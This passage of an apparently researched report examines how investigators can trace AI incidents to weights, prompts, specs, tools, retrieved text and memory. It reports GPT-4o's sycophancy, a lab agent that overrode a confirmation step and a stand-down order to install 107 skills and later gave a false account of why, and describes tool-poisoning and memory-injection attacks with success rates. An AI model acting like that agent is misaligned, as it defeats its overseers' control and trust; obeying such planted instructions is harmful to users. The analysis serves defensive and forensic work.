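Comparing Pliny's two prompts could not have identified the cause, because they showed what OpenAI changed afterward to reduce the flattery. The flattery became worse on April 24 and 25, so the useful comparison would have been between the prompts from just before and just after the rollout. Even if an instruction against flattery helps, the fault may still be in the weights, because a prompt can partly compensate for it.

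The sources also disagree about when the second prompt was in use. Willison treated it as Sunday night's fix, whereas Goldman described it as the prompt that followed the rollback. If Goldman is right, both the prompt and the weights had changed between the two samples, and either could have caused any difference in behavior. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out at the time that OpenAI had deployed new weights as well as a new prompt.

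Separating the effects of the weights and the prompt would require testing both sets of weights with both prompts on the same questions. ChatGPT's users could not choose either component, and OpenAI, which could, published no such comparison. OpenAI stated in its postmortem that the revised prompt reduced much of the harm, but gave no figures.

Even a clear result would apply only to those weights. The line about matching the user's vibe closely resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior that July. Both companies could be right, because whether an instruction causes harm can depend on the model and the setting.

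### A rule the model did not follow

OpenAI's Model Spec already had a written rule against sycophancy. In the passage Nolan quotes, the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time." Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

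But the rule was probably not in the model's input when it answered. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* explains that companies usually write specs for human readers, and a model may have no access to them when it responds. The Spec could have prevented the flattery earlier, in training or testing, but in April 2025 it failed at both stages. The combined reward signals favored flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for the rule, although its expert testers were supposed to know the Spec well. Sunday's prompt revision then put a similar rule into the model's input.

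The relevant edition of the Spec is the one used in training. In the April 11 edition, OpenAI (2025) instructed the assistant to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore earlier or later ones, unless OpenAI's own instructions required otherwise. That edition came out 13 days before the rollout, so at least some of the training may have relied on the February 12 edition or on an internal draft. OpenAI has not said which version it used.

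OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why a model's behavior can differ from the published Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior it expects up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers in tests for reasons that don't carry over to real use. The flattery best fits the case where training accidentally teaches the opposite of a rule, since the rule already existed and the new reward signals worked against it. A delay in training would be a much more likely explanation if OpenAI had added the rule only that week.

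### Which edition belongs to which model

OpenAI makes it easy to find out what the Spec said on a given date. Editions have their own dated web addresses, and OpenAI's GitHub repository contains the source text and an archive of editions released from February 12, 2025 onward. The archive omits the first edition, from 2024. The company's release notes summarize later changes, including those of September, October and December 2025 and August 18, 2026.

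Judging an older model by the latest edition of the Spec can lead to mistakes. The August 2026 update removed guidance for models that do not reason before answering, such as GPT-4o. Until September 2025, the Spec's highest-level rules had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages. OpenAI then ranked the rules higher, so whether a system message could override such a rule might depend on the edition. Changes to the Spec have also become an issue in the lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI.

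The same difficulty affects measurements of how well models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's provisions. GPT-5 Thinking was given the Spec and graded each response from 1 to 7. A response counted as compliant if the median of five grades was at least 6. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

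Guo and Wolfe note that some improvement is expected because the Spec has changed since the older models were trained. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore involve rules that did not exist when it was trained. Grading each model against its own edition of the Spec would separate these from real failures, but OpenAI does not name an edition in its model release notes. The published score is also labeled only "GPT-4o," with no indication of which version the researchers tested.

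Anthropic's constitution probably has a more direct effect on training. Anthropic says it writes the document primarily for Claude and uses it at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Some of the text can end up in the weights. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used that document in training. Anthropic published the full constitution on January 21, 2026.

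Given that order of events, it is unclear which version was used for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic could have revised the document between training the model and publishing the text. Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document" and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website. In its announcement, it does not mention an archive of older versions or match versions to models. It also notes that some specialized models do not fully fit the constitution, so an investigator would first have to check whether it applied to the model.

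Anthropic reports how well its models follow the document. In its summary of results for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026, Anthropic describes the model's adherence to "Claude's constitution" as particularly high but does not specify a version. Chan, who found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specs, wants developers to report test results for each behavior a spec covers and to describe how the spec influences training data. Developers would also have to name the version of the spec for those reports to be useful after an incident.

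## Claude Code in spring 2026: three overlapping changes outside the weights

OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on an update to the weights and reversed it within days. A year later, Anthropic took longer to explain the faults in Claude Code, which had several overlapping causes in the harness. For weeks, users complained that the tool had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported that several had canceled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. In a postmortem published on April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes and found no fault in its API or in the systems that run the models.

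### Effort, lost reasoning and a length limit

The first change concerned reasoning effort, a setting that Claude Code sends with each request. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort affects not only how long the model thinks but also how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Lowering the setting can therefore change what Claude does to a user's code.

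On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort level from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort did slightly worse and was much faster on most tasks. A dialog told users about the new default, and most of them kept it. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic went back to high, on April 7 by its own account.

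The second change was a bug in how Claude Code handled earlier reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also keeps the processed conversation in a cache for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. After an idle hour the cache is gone, and Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again. A change on March 26 was meant to reduce that cost, but it went wrong as follows:

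1. A user returns to a session after more than an hour.
2. Claude Code tells the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning and drop the rest. It should do this once.
3. Because of the bug, it repeats the instruction with every request until the user closes the program.
4. If the user sends a message while Claude is in the middle of using a tool, a new turn begins, and Claude loses even the reasoning behind its current step.

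The bug made Claude repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because the conversation kept changing, later requests also missed the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company fixed the bug on April 10 in version 2.1.101.

The third change was a line added to the system prompt because Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, tended to be wordy. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later ran ablations on the prompt with a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

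Unlike xAI and OpenAI, Anthropic published a figure for the effect of a prompt line. But the figure comes from a single evaluation, and the postmortem doesn't give the number of runs, the margin of error, or a result for Sonnet 4.6, which it also lists as affected. It attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes," which it doesn't identify, so the same line might have done less harm in a different prompt.

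### What the date of a session leaves open

The date of a session rules out some of these changes. Going by the postmortem, one change could have affected a session on March 10, two on March 30, one on April 8, none on April 12, and one on April 18.

However, the release notes give a later end date for the first change. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the April 7 release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud provider. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back in a later release, which Anthropic (2026) dates to April 22 and the blogger arknill, who compared the postmortem with the changelog, dates to April 21. Max subscribers therefore had the lower default for about 48 days, two weeks longer than the postmortem suggests. They still had it on April 20, when Anthropic says all three problems were resolved.

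The table combines both sources and assumes that the user had installed the latest version.

| Session | Lower default effort | Discarded reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Possible | No | No |
| March 30 | Possible | Possible after an idle hour | No |
| April 8 | Pro and Max plans only | Possible after an idle hour | No |
| April 12 | Pro and Max plans only | No | No |
| April 18 | Pro and Max plans only, on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 | No | Possible |

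Even for March 10, the date can establish no more than "possible." The March 4 release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, mentions only Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show when Pro subscribers or Sonnet 4.6 users moved to medium.

The investigator also needs to know which model was in use. Opus 4.7 was not available until April 16, so of the three changes, only the length limit could have affected it. According to Anthropic's weekly digest, Opus 4.7 became the default on the Max plan that week. A Max subscriber who accepted the new default was working at its higher effort level on April 18. One who stayed with Opus 4.6 could have had both medium effort and the length limit.

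The client version matters because Anthropic delivered its fixes in new releases. Someone who had not updated by April 12 could still have had the reasoning bug, and someone still using the April 15 version on April 18 would probably not have had the length limit. The transcript that Claude Code saves on the user's machine records the version in use during the session, which may differ from the version installed now.

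The transcript also has timestamps, so an investigator can look for a gap of more than an hour. A gap alone doesn't prove that the fault affected the session, because restarting the program would have cleared the faulty flag. Idle sessions are routine for some people, although Anthropic called them a corner case. Willison had 11 open when the postmortem came out and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

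Effort is the hardest of these to reconstruct. Users could set it with a command, in a settings file or through an environment variable, and typing "ultrathink" raised it for a single turn. From March 19, a skill (a reusable set of instructions) could also override it, so two consecutive requests in one session could run at different levels. Anthropic didn't add effort to Claude Code's usage records until April 22, so companies that collected those records could not use them to look up the level for earlier requests.

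A settings file is weak evidence too. In one of the user reports that arknill collected in the days around the postmortem, a hidden flag overrode the effort level in the settings file until the user changed it by hand. In another, a user had assigned helper agents to the cheaper Haiku model, but all the work ran on Opus. If these reports are right, a settings file records what the user asked for, which may differ from what Claude Code sent.

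Even with the model, version and plan known, a session on March 30 could have run at medium or high effort, with its earlier reasoning either intact or discarded, which makes four possible configurations. It could also have switched from one configuration to another partway through, after the user returned from a break such as lunch.

Most users could not have known to ask these questions. Anthropic announced the effort change in the release notes as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness." But arknill searched 3,285 lines of the changelog and found no mention of Anthropic introducing or removing the reasoning bug or the length limit. Users can compare system prompts between versions through *Claude Code Changelog*, marckrenn's unofficial archive of prompts and feature flags extracted from each release, although arknill concluded that they cannot.

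Such an archive could help settle a dispute about the third change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn them. But the words this user quotes, "short and concise," do not come from the line about 25 and 100 words and may belong to another instruction that Anthropic never promised to remove. Comparing the extracted prompts from just before and after the April 20 release would show which line disappeared.

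### Why Anthropic was slow to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, when only the effort change was in place. At first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Many employees used a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One was an internal experiment with how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and inadvertently suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

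The display experiment also makes it harder to trace what happened to an individual user. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the experiment protected ordinary users, as well as the company's testers, from the bug. If it did, an investigator would have to know which display a user had before concluding that an idle hour had triggered the bug.

Anthropic tested the prompt line for several weeks before releasing it, but none of the evaluations it used showed a decline. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of evaluations, and one of them showed a decline.

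Anthropic announced several remedies:

- More of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and the company would keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tooling would make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes meant for one model would reach only that model.
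- Any change that might make Claude less capable would go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- Anthropic's automated code reviewer would see more of the surrounding code.

Some evidence supported the last of these. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the faulty code changes and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single test on a bug the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would catch bugs in ordinary work.

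In July 2026, two members of the Claude Code team described their current practice to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The system prompt now had an owner who had to approve every change. The team used different prompts for different models, and had cut the one for its newest models by 80%. After an incident, the team added the code changes that caused it to a test set for its automated reviewer. Cat Wu said these checks did not give them complete confidence in a prompt change, and that the team was still building tests for behavior that annoyed users. The interview is reasonable evidence that Anthropic kept some of its promises, but Wu gave no figures on how many bad changes the checks had stopped, so it doesn't show how well the remedies worked.

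### The Laurenzo audit

Three weeks before the postmortem, a user had also tried to find the cause. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint on April 2 that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. The complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

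The user benvanik (2026) posted the full text, with the same figures, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. This copy describes the source as "my extensive data" and credits someone called Ben with building the analysis tools, so the logs probably came mainly from one engineer. They cover four projects between January 30 and April 1. Most of January's logs were missing, which the engineer blamed on Claude.

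| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A user's own logs are well suited to this kind of question because they record which files the agent opened, what it changed and when the user stopped it, and anyone who has the logs can repeat the count. The figures show that Claude behaved quite differently on this engineer's projects in March than in early February.

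The postmortem supports part of the audit's explanation. Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4, which should reduce the number of files Claude reads, and the audit found such a reduction. But reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before that change. The reasoning bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the length limit came two weeks after the logs ended. InfoQ therefore overstated the match when it judged that the symptoms "align closely" with all three causes.

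Something else must explain the decline in February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the complaint and reposted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. He pointed to February 9, when Claude Code began using "adaptive thinking" with the newly released Opus 4.6. In this mode, the model decides how long to reason instead of working with a fixed budget, as it had before. Both this change and the switch to new weights fit the timing well. The audit doesn't separate its results by model, although the transcripts record which model was used.

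The engineer's work changed as well. The engineer ran one to three sessions at once in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last. Some of the decline could reflect different tasks. Comparing similar tasks within the same project would be a fairer test.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the audit, and some of the audit's figures are inconsistent. It reports that a script caught Claude trying to stop work or avoid responsibility 173 times after March 8, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176. It also emphasizes that the script caught nothing before March 8, but the script may not have existed before then, since the engineer wrote it in response to these incidents.

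The claim that API requests rose eightyfold from February to March is even more doubtful. The audit's other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, yet the audit counts only 1,498 requests for all of February. One request can lead to several tool calls, but an average of more than ten is hard to believe. Some of February's logs are probably missing too.

Gaps of this kind were a known problem. The April changelog lists fixes for bugs that left messages unsaved if the user typed them while Claude was working, let writes fail without warning, and let a cleanup process delete conversations after 30 days against the user's settings.

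### Local logs and Anthropic's telemetry

The audit's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning and then hidden the evidence. The text of the reasoning disappeared from the engineer's transcripts between March 5 and March 12, but each block still carried a signature, a string of characters. Where the text was available, its length correlated closely with the signature's (0.97). The audit used this correlation to estimate that the typical block had shrunk from 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month, before the text disappeared.

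Cherny answered that only the display had changed. He said the model still reasoned as before, but Claude Code had stopped requesting summaries of the reasoning, which made the tool faster. If so, an analysis of local transcripts would find empty blocks even when Claude had thought at length. The engineer had also put a proxy between Claude Code and the API and found that no reasoning text was arriving. That finding fits either explanation, because the proxy could capture only what Anthropic sent back.

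The signature estimates don't depend on the text being visible, so Cherny's answer doesn't refute them. They show that something changed in February, and Cherny did not dispute the fall. But that answer implies that the text used to calibrate the estimates was itself a summary, and the audit had to assume that signatures still related to reasoning in the same way after the display changed. McCanna warns users of more recent models about the same limitation, which is that the files on their machines cannot reproduce the reasoning behind an agent's actions.

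Anthropic could answer some of these questions from its own records. About five hours after the first reply, Cherny reported on five transcripts whose IDs another user had submitted. Telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic, showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service's API, while its answers were correct in the turns with extensive reasoning.

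Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off. The user did so and soon reported more poor results, so adaptive thinking was not the whole explanation. Five transcripts chosen for their poor results are also a small, biased sample. Still, the telemetry ruled out one possible cause within hours, which the user could not have done from the saved transcripts. The postmortem later that month does not mention adaptive thinking, and the three causes it lists cannot explain poor results in a session that ran at high effort before April 16 and had never been idle.

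The server's records also had gaps. They could show that Claude had not reasoned before an answer, but someone who knew the project had to notice that the answer was false. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

Users could also have collected better evidence. Claude Code sent the effort level, the instruction to discard reasoning and the system prompt from the user's machine, so a proxy that saved complete outgoing requests would have captured all three changes. The audit reported only on the responses. On April 16, in the same release that arknill identifies as introducing the length limit, Anthropic added an option to log the full body of each request and response. A user who turned it on that day would have recorded the new prompt line a week before Anthropic disclosed it. But the log would not have shown how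 much the model reasoned before answering, or which experiments were running on Anthropic's servers.

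## An agent's instruction files, tools, memory and retrieved text

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline were all in software that Anthropic wrote and released. An agent also acts on text from outside that software, such as instruction files on the user's machine, descriptions of third-party tools, web pages, and notes from earlier sessions. Any of these can change without a new release, and the developer may have no copy of them.

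### The 107 unauthorized skills

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in a system of six agents at a University of Cincinnati lab. The primary agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations, and an oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The two exchanged messages through shared files. The primary agent could run commands on the lab's computer without approval.

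The agent's standing guidelines were in a text file called SOUL.md. A harness typically loads such instruction files into the model's input, so they work much like a system prompt that the user can edit. The file included one instruction to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about" and another to "be resourceful before asking," neither of which mentioned installing software.

On the day of the incident, the lab's head asked both agents about a command-line tool for Google's office apps. The primary agent recommended installing it immediately, the oversight agent objected, and the head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then sent the primary agent a message to stand down, which it acknowledged. Six hours later the head forwarded a social media thread praising the same tool, for discussion only. The next twelve minutes went as follows:

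1. The head asked for insights from the day. The agent called the lab's systems "brittle" and presented the tool as the solution.
2. The head replied "continué," meaning "keep talking." The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and ran the first command in the same turn.
3. That command stopped to ask for confirmation. The agent ran it again with an option that skips the question. This installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17.
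4. The agent tried to log in to the tool, found that the program was missing, and installed it for the whole system.
5. A second login attempt needed more Google software. The agent tried to install that with administrator rights, and the computer refused.
6. The head asked what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did.

Cuadros and Maiga list the evidence for each of their main claims. Some of it is much more direct than the rest.

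| Claim | Evidence | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed 107 skills | Log of its commands; 124 skill folders on disk, 17 of them the lab's own | Documented |
| It overwrote the skill registry | Comparison of the registry file before and after | Documented |
| It had received the order to stand down | Messages between the agents, including its acknowledgment | Documented for six hours earlier |
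| Its guidelines conflicted and did not cover installation | SOUL.md and the lab's other configuration files | Documented for the files, inferred for the model's input |
| "Continué" meant "keep talking" | Chat log for the word, the head's usual way of speaking for the meaning | Word documented, meaning inferred |
| The forwarded thread contributed to the installation | Order of events; the agent's later explanation | Inferred |

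The command log and the file comparisons are strong evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or on the model's explanation. The log is more accurate than the summary table in the paper's main text, which merges the two failed logins and places them after the system-wide installation. In the log, the first failure comes before the installation and probably prompted it.

The evidence about the agent's instructions is weaker. Cuadros and Maiga cite SOUL.md by line number. They also compared versions of another instruction file, AGENTS.md, and found that the lab added a "zero tolerance" rule on system modifications only after the incident. This establishes what the files contained, but the evidence they list does not include a saved copy of the complete input Gemini received. The agent could also write files on the same machine. Nothing suggests it edited its own instructions, but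 an investigator should check whether an agent could also have altered the version history.

A copy of the model's input would have been most useful for finding out why the model didn't follow the order to stand down. If the order was still in the input, the model disregarded it. If the harness had lost the order over the six hours, a more obedient model would not have helped. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce such refusals instead of leaving them as messages, and enforcement would have worked in either case.

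The agent's own explanations cannot settle this. About 18 hours after the incident, the agent told the oversight agent that the installation had failed because of a missing dependency. When the lab's head questioned it later, the agent described a "catastrophic error" in which the thread had outweighed the order to stand down. The second account fits Cuadros and Maiga's interpretation better, but it is inconsistent about whether the order came earlier that day or the day before. They treat it as a generated narrative and base their claims about behavior on the logs.

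The incident also changed the configuration for everything the agent did next. At about 18 hours, the oversight agent found and removed the system-wide program, and the lab introduced the zero-tolerance rule. But the registry still listed the 107 new skills and none of the original 17 until a fuller review on the third day. An investigator examining a response from the second day would need the configuration with both the new rule and the damaged registry, though nobody at the lab knew about the damage at the time. It is unclear whether the harness ever loaded any of the new skills.

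This single case shows that such an escalation can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the thread caused it. The agent had already recommended the tool, its guidelines conflicted, and no software restricted its commands, any of which may have contributed. It had run for about two weeks without a comparable incident, which is a short baseline. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that isolating the thread's effect would take a controlled experiment that varies only the forwarded content. They also disclose that Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, so the interpretation of "continué" does not come from a neutral observer. Their term "ambient persuasion" refers to ordinary content *preceding* unauthorized action, and the logs cannot support a stronger claim.

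### Tool definitions that change after approval

The agent in Cincinnati installed its new skills without permission. In other deployments, someone approves a tool once and the harness keeps using it, even if the tool later changes.

A model normally can't inspect a tool's code, so it uses the text definition in its input to decide whether and how to call the tool. The description in that definition can also affect actions unrelated to the tool. In an attack called tool poisoning, the description contains hidden instructions, such as to read a file of passwords before doing anything else.

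Third parties that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can rewrite a tool's description after a customer has approved it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose owner changes it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload them, without changing its name or version number. According to the proposal, harnesses typically don't check a definition again once the user has approved the tool. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, reported that harnesses did not alert users to changed definitions either.

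The public registry of MCP servers is little help in reconstructing an old tool definition. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. The registry keeps past versions of each server's short description, software packages and web address, but not of its tool definitions. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, the recorded meaning or destination had changed at least once for 40.6% while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases the server had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's harness can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

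*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. This rate is compatible with Kraishan's data, in which about 15% of servers across the whole registry had ever changed their description. Kraishan's higher figures cover up to eleven months and leave out servers with a single version.

Neither study tracked the live tool definitions that reach a model, and these may change more often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers across successive versions and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

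Deployers can protect themselves in part by *version pinning*, which means installing one exact version of a server's software instead of the newest. This works if the software runs on the deployer's own machines, but not if it runs on a remote server, where the owner decides what is installed.

They can also compute a content hash of each definition when they approve it and again whenever the harness fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, the harness can block the tool or ask for a new approval. If the harness also logs the hash with every request, an investigator can match the request to the approved text, provided somebody kept the text. The protocol doesn't do this itself. The example tool call in Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of its July revision had headers for the protocol version and the tool's name, but none for a version or hash of the definition.

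Hashes can be compared only if everyone computes them the same way. FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide for developers of MCP servers, offers no standard hash because users disagree about which fields to include. A hash of the parameter format alone would stay the same if someone poisoned the description. Formatting also affects the hash. When Bharti recomputed 781 stored hashes but skipped the original program's step of removing stray spaces, 34 unchanged descriptions appeared to have changed.

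A stricter method is to copy the definitions into the deployer's own code. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* describes a program that does this. The definitions then change only when the deployer accepts an edit, and the code's revision history records them. But the calls still go to the original server, so the tool's behavior can change while its definition stays the same.

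Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *ProbeID*. They pinned 16 MCP servers to exact versions, recorded the responses of 59 tools, and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses despite the pins. Three were weather tools with updated content. Three others worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because the pin did not cover a library they depended on. The seventh recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. A hash of a tool's definition cannot detect a change in the tool's behavior if the definition stays the same.

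Chen and colleagues propose saving a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval and repeating the calls later to check for changes. They tried this with an agent after altering some of its tools without changing the tools' descriptions. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behavior. The benchmark counted every task as a success with or without the check, so an investigator who looked only for failed tasks would have missed the problem.

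The best evidence of how a tool behaved during an incident is the response the agent received at the time, because querying the server again may return a different response or none. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

### Retrieved text and Grok 4's surname

Search tools are especially hard to trace because their results are meant to change. Chen and colleagues scored how far each tool's responses had moved from the original ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The Amazon documentation tool's score rose from 0.10 to 1.00 by day 55, although its recorded version never changed.

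Search results also contributed to one of xAI's problems in July 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The meme came from the Grok bot on X, which had used that name about a week earlier. xAI had since deleted the old instructions it blamed for the bot's posts, but Grok 4 could still retrieve material about them online.

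xAI responded by changing the prompt. A new instruction told Grok that for questions about its own identity, third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted," and that it should avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added "even when asked." It also dealt with a related problem. Users who asked Grok 4 "What do you think?" could get an answer based on a search for the views of xAI or Elon Musk. Willison had already written about searches limited to Musk's posts, so there was some outside evidence for this second explanation.

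The public repository shows exactly how xAI changed the prompt, but not what Grok found in its searches. The statement names no query, page or post. A reader comparing the old and new prompts could see that xAI was worried about search results, but couldn't confirm which result had led to which answer.

A link would not have been enough either. The owner of a page can edit or delete it, and a search engine can rank it differently an hour later. To reconstruct what a model retrieved, a deployer needs to save four things for each search:

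- **The query that the search tool received.** The model often writes the query, so it can differ from the user's question. A user's "What is your surname?" might become a search for Grok's name.
- **The version of the index.** An index is the prepared collection of text that the tool searches. A company can number the versions of its own index. For an outside search engine, it may have to record the time of the search instead, along with any filters.
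- **The passages returned, word for word.** They should be in the form the harness passed to the model, after any shortening.
- **Their order.** If the harness passes on the first five results, a page that drops from fifth to sixth place disappears from the input.

A saved copy of a document can mislead an investigator because the model may have received only part of it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, uploaded files to several chat apps and asked the models to describe what they had received. Gemini's replies indicated that it received only excerpts from the beginning and end of long documents. This is weak evidence because it is a model's account of its own input. If the account is right, an investigator with the full file could attribute the model's action to a page it never received.

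Saved passages would make the surname case easy to check. If "MechaHitler" appears in the text Grok retrieved, xAI's explanation is very likely correct. Otherwise, the name must have come from somewhere else, such as the weights or an earlier turn.

### Memory as configuration from an earlier session

Saved memory is also retrieved text, but the system wrote it during an earlier session. It can affect a response long after the original conversation or document is gone. An investigator therefore has to find out which memories were in the input, when the system wrote them, and what material it wrote them from.

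Pulipaka and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit an assistant's memory. The attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or code repository. When a user asks the assistant to work with that source, the assistant saves a false memory, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The memory can then affect a later conversation in which the source no longer appears.

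For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The researchers tested six models on each step. They tested the first step with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory; 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, such as which brand it recommends, and 200 were meant to change its actions as an agent. For the later steps, they used 400 of the false memories in new sessions, where half of the tasks were on a related topic. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

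The table gives the range across the six models for related tasks, with the models themselves deciding what to save.

| Step | Conversation | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the false memory | 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) | 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| Retrieves it in a later session | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| Acts on it once retrieved | 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
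| All three in sequence | 41.0% to 73.9% | 3.0% to 66.0% |

When the later task was unrelated, the whole attack worked at most 1% of the time in conversations and 5% in agent tasks.

The last row comes from a separate test that followed each attack from beginning to end, so its rates can differ from the product of the rates for the individual steps. For GPT-5.4's agent tasks, that product is about 79% (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83), but no model exceeded 66% in the full test. One likely reason is that the researchers tested the later steps with memories that models had saved on direct request, which may have been clearer than those the attacks produced.

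The researchers did not have the companies' actual system prompts, so they rebuilt them from leaked copies and, for Claude, compared the result with Anthropic's published notes. However, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came mainly from a copy for Opus 4.6, and the one for GPT-5.4 from a copy for GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro received a generic prompt based on OpenAI's. To save money, the researchers also cut Claude's prompt from about 252,000 characters to roughly a tenth of that. In a comparison on 50 cases, the attack succeeded 32 times with the full prompt and 31 times with the short one, so the cut probably made little difference.

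Errors in the rebuilt prompts could matter more, because the results depended on the harness as well as the weights. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modeled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modeled on Claude and Gemini. The researchers therefore tried some of the attacks in the companies' real apps. The attacks worked in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. All of them had already succeeded in the simulation, so these rates don't measure how often a new attack would work.

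The study also suggests why a suspicious memory is hard to trace. Models usually paraphrase what they save, so searching old documents for the memory's exact words may find nothing. In some systems, such as Mem0, a separate program writes the memories and may do so only after the harmful text has entered the conversation. The system should therefore record the source when it writes a memory. It should also log deletions, since a user who discovers a false memory will probably delete it before anyone investigates.

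### Matching an agent's sentences to their sources

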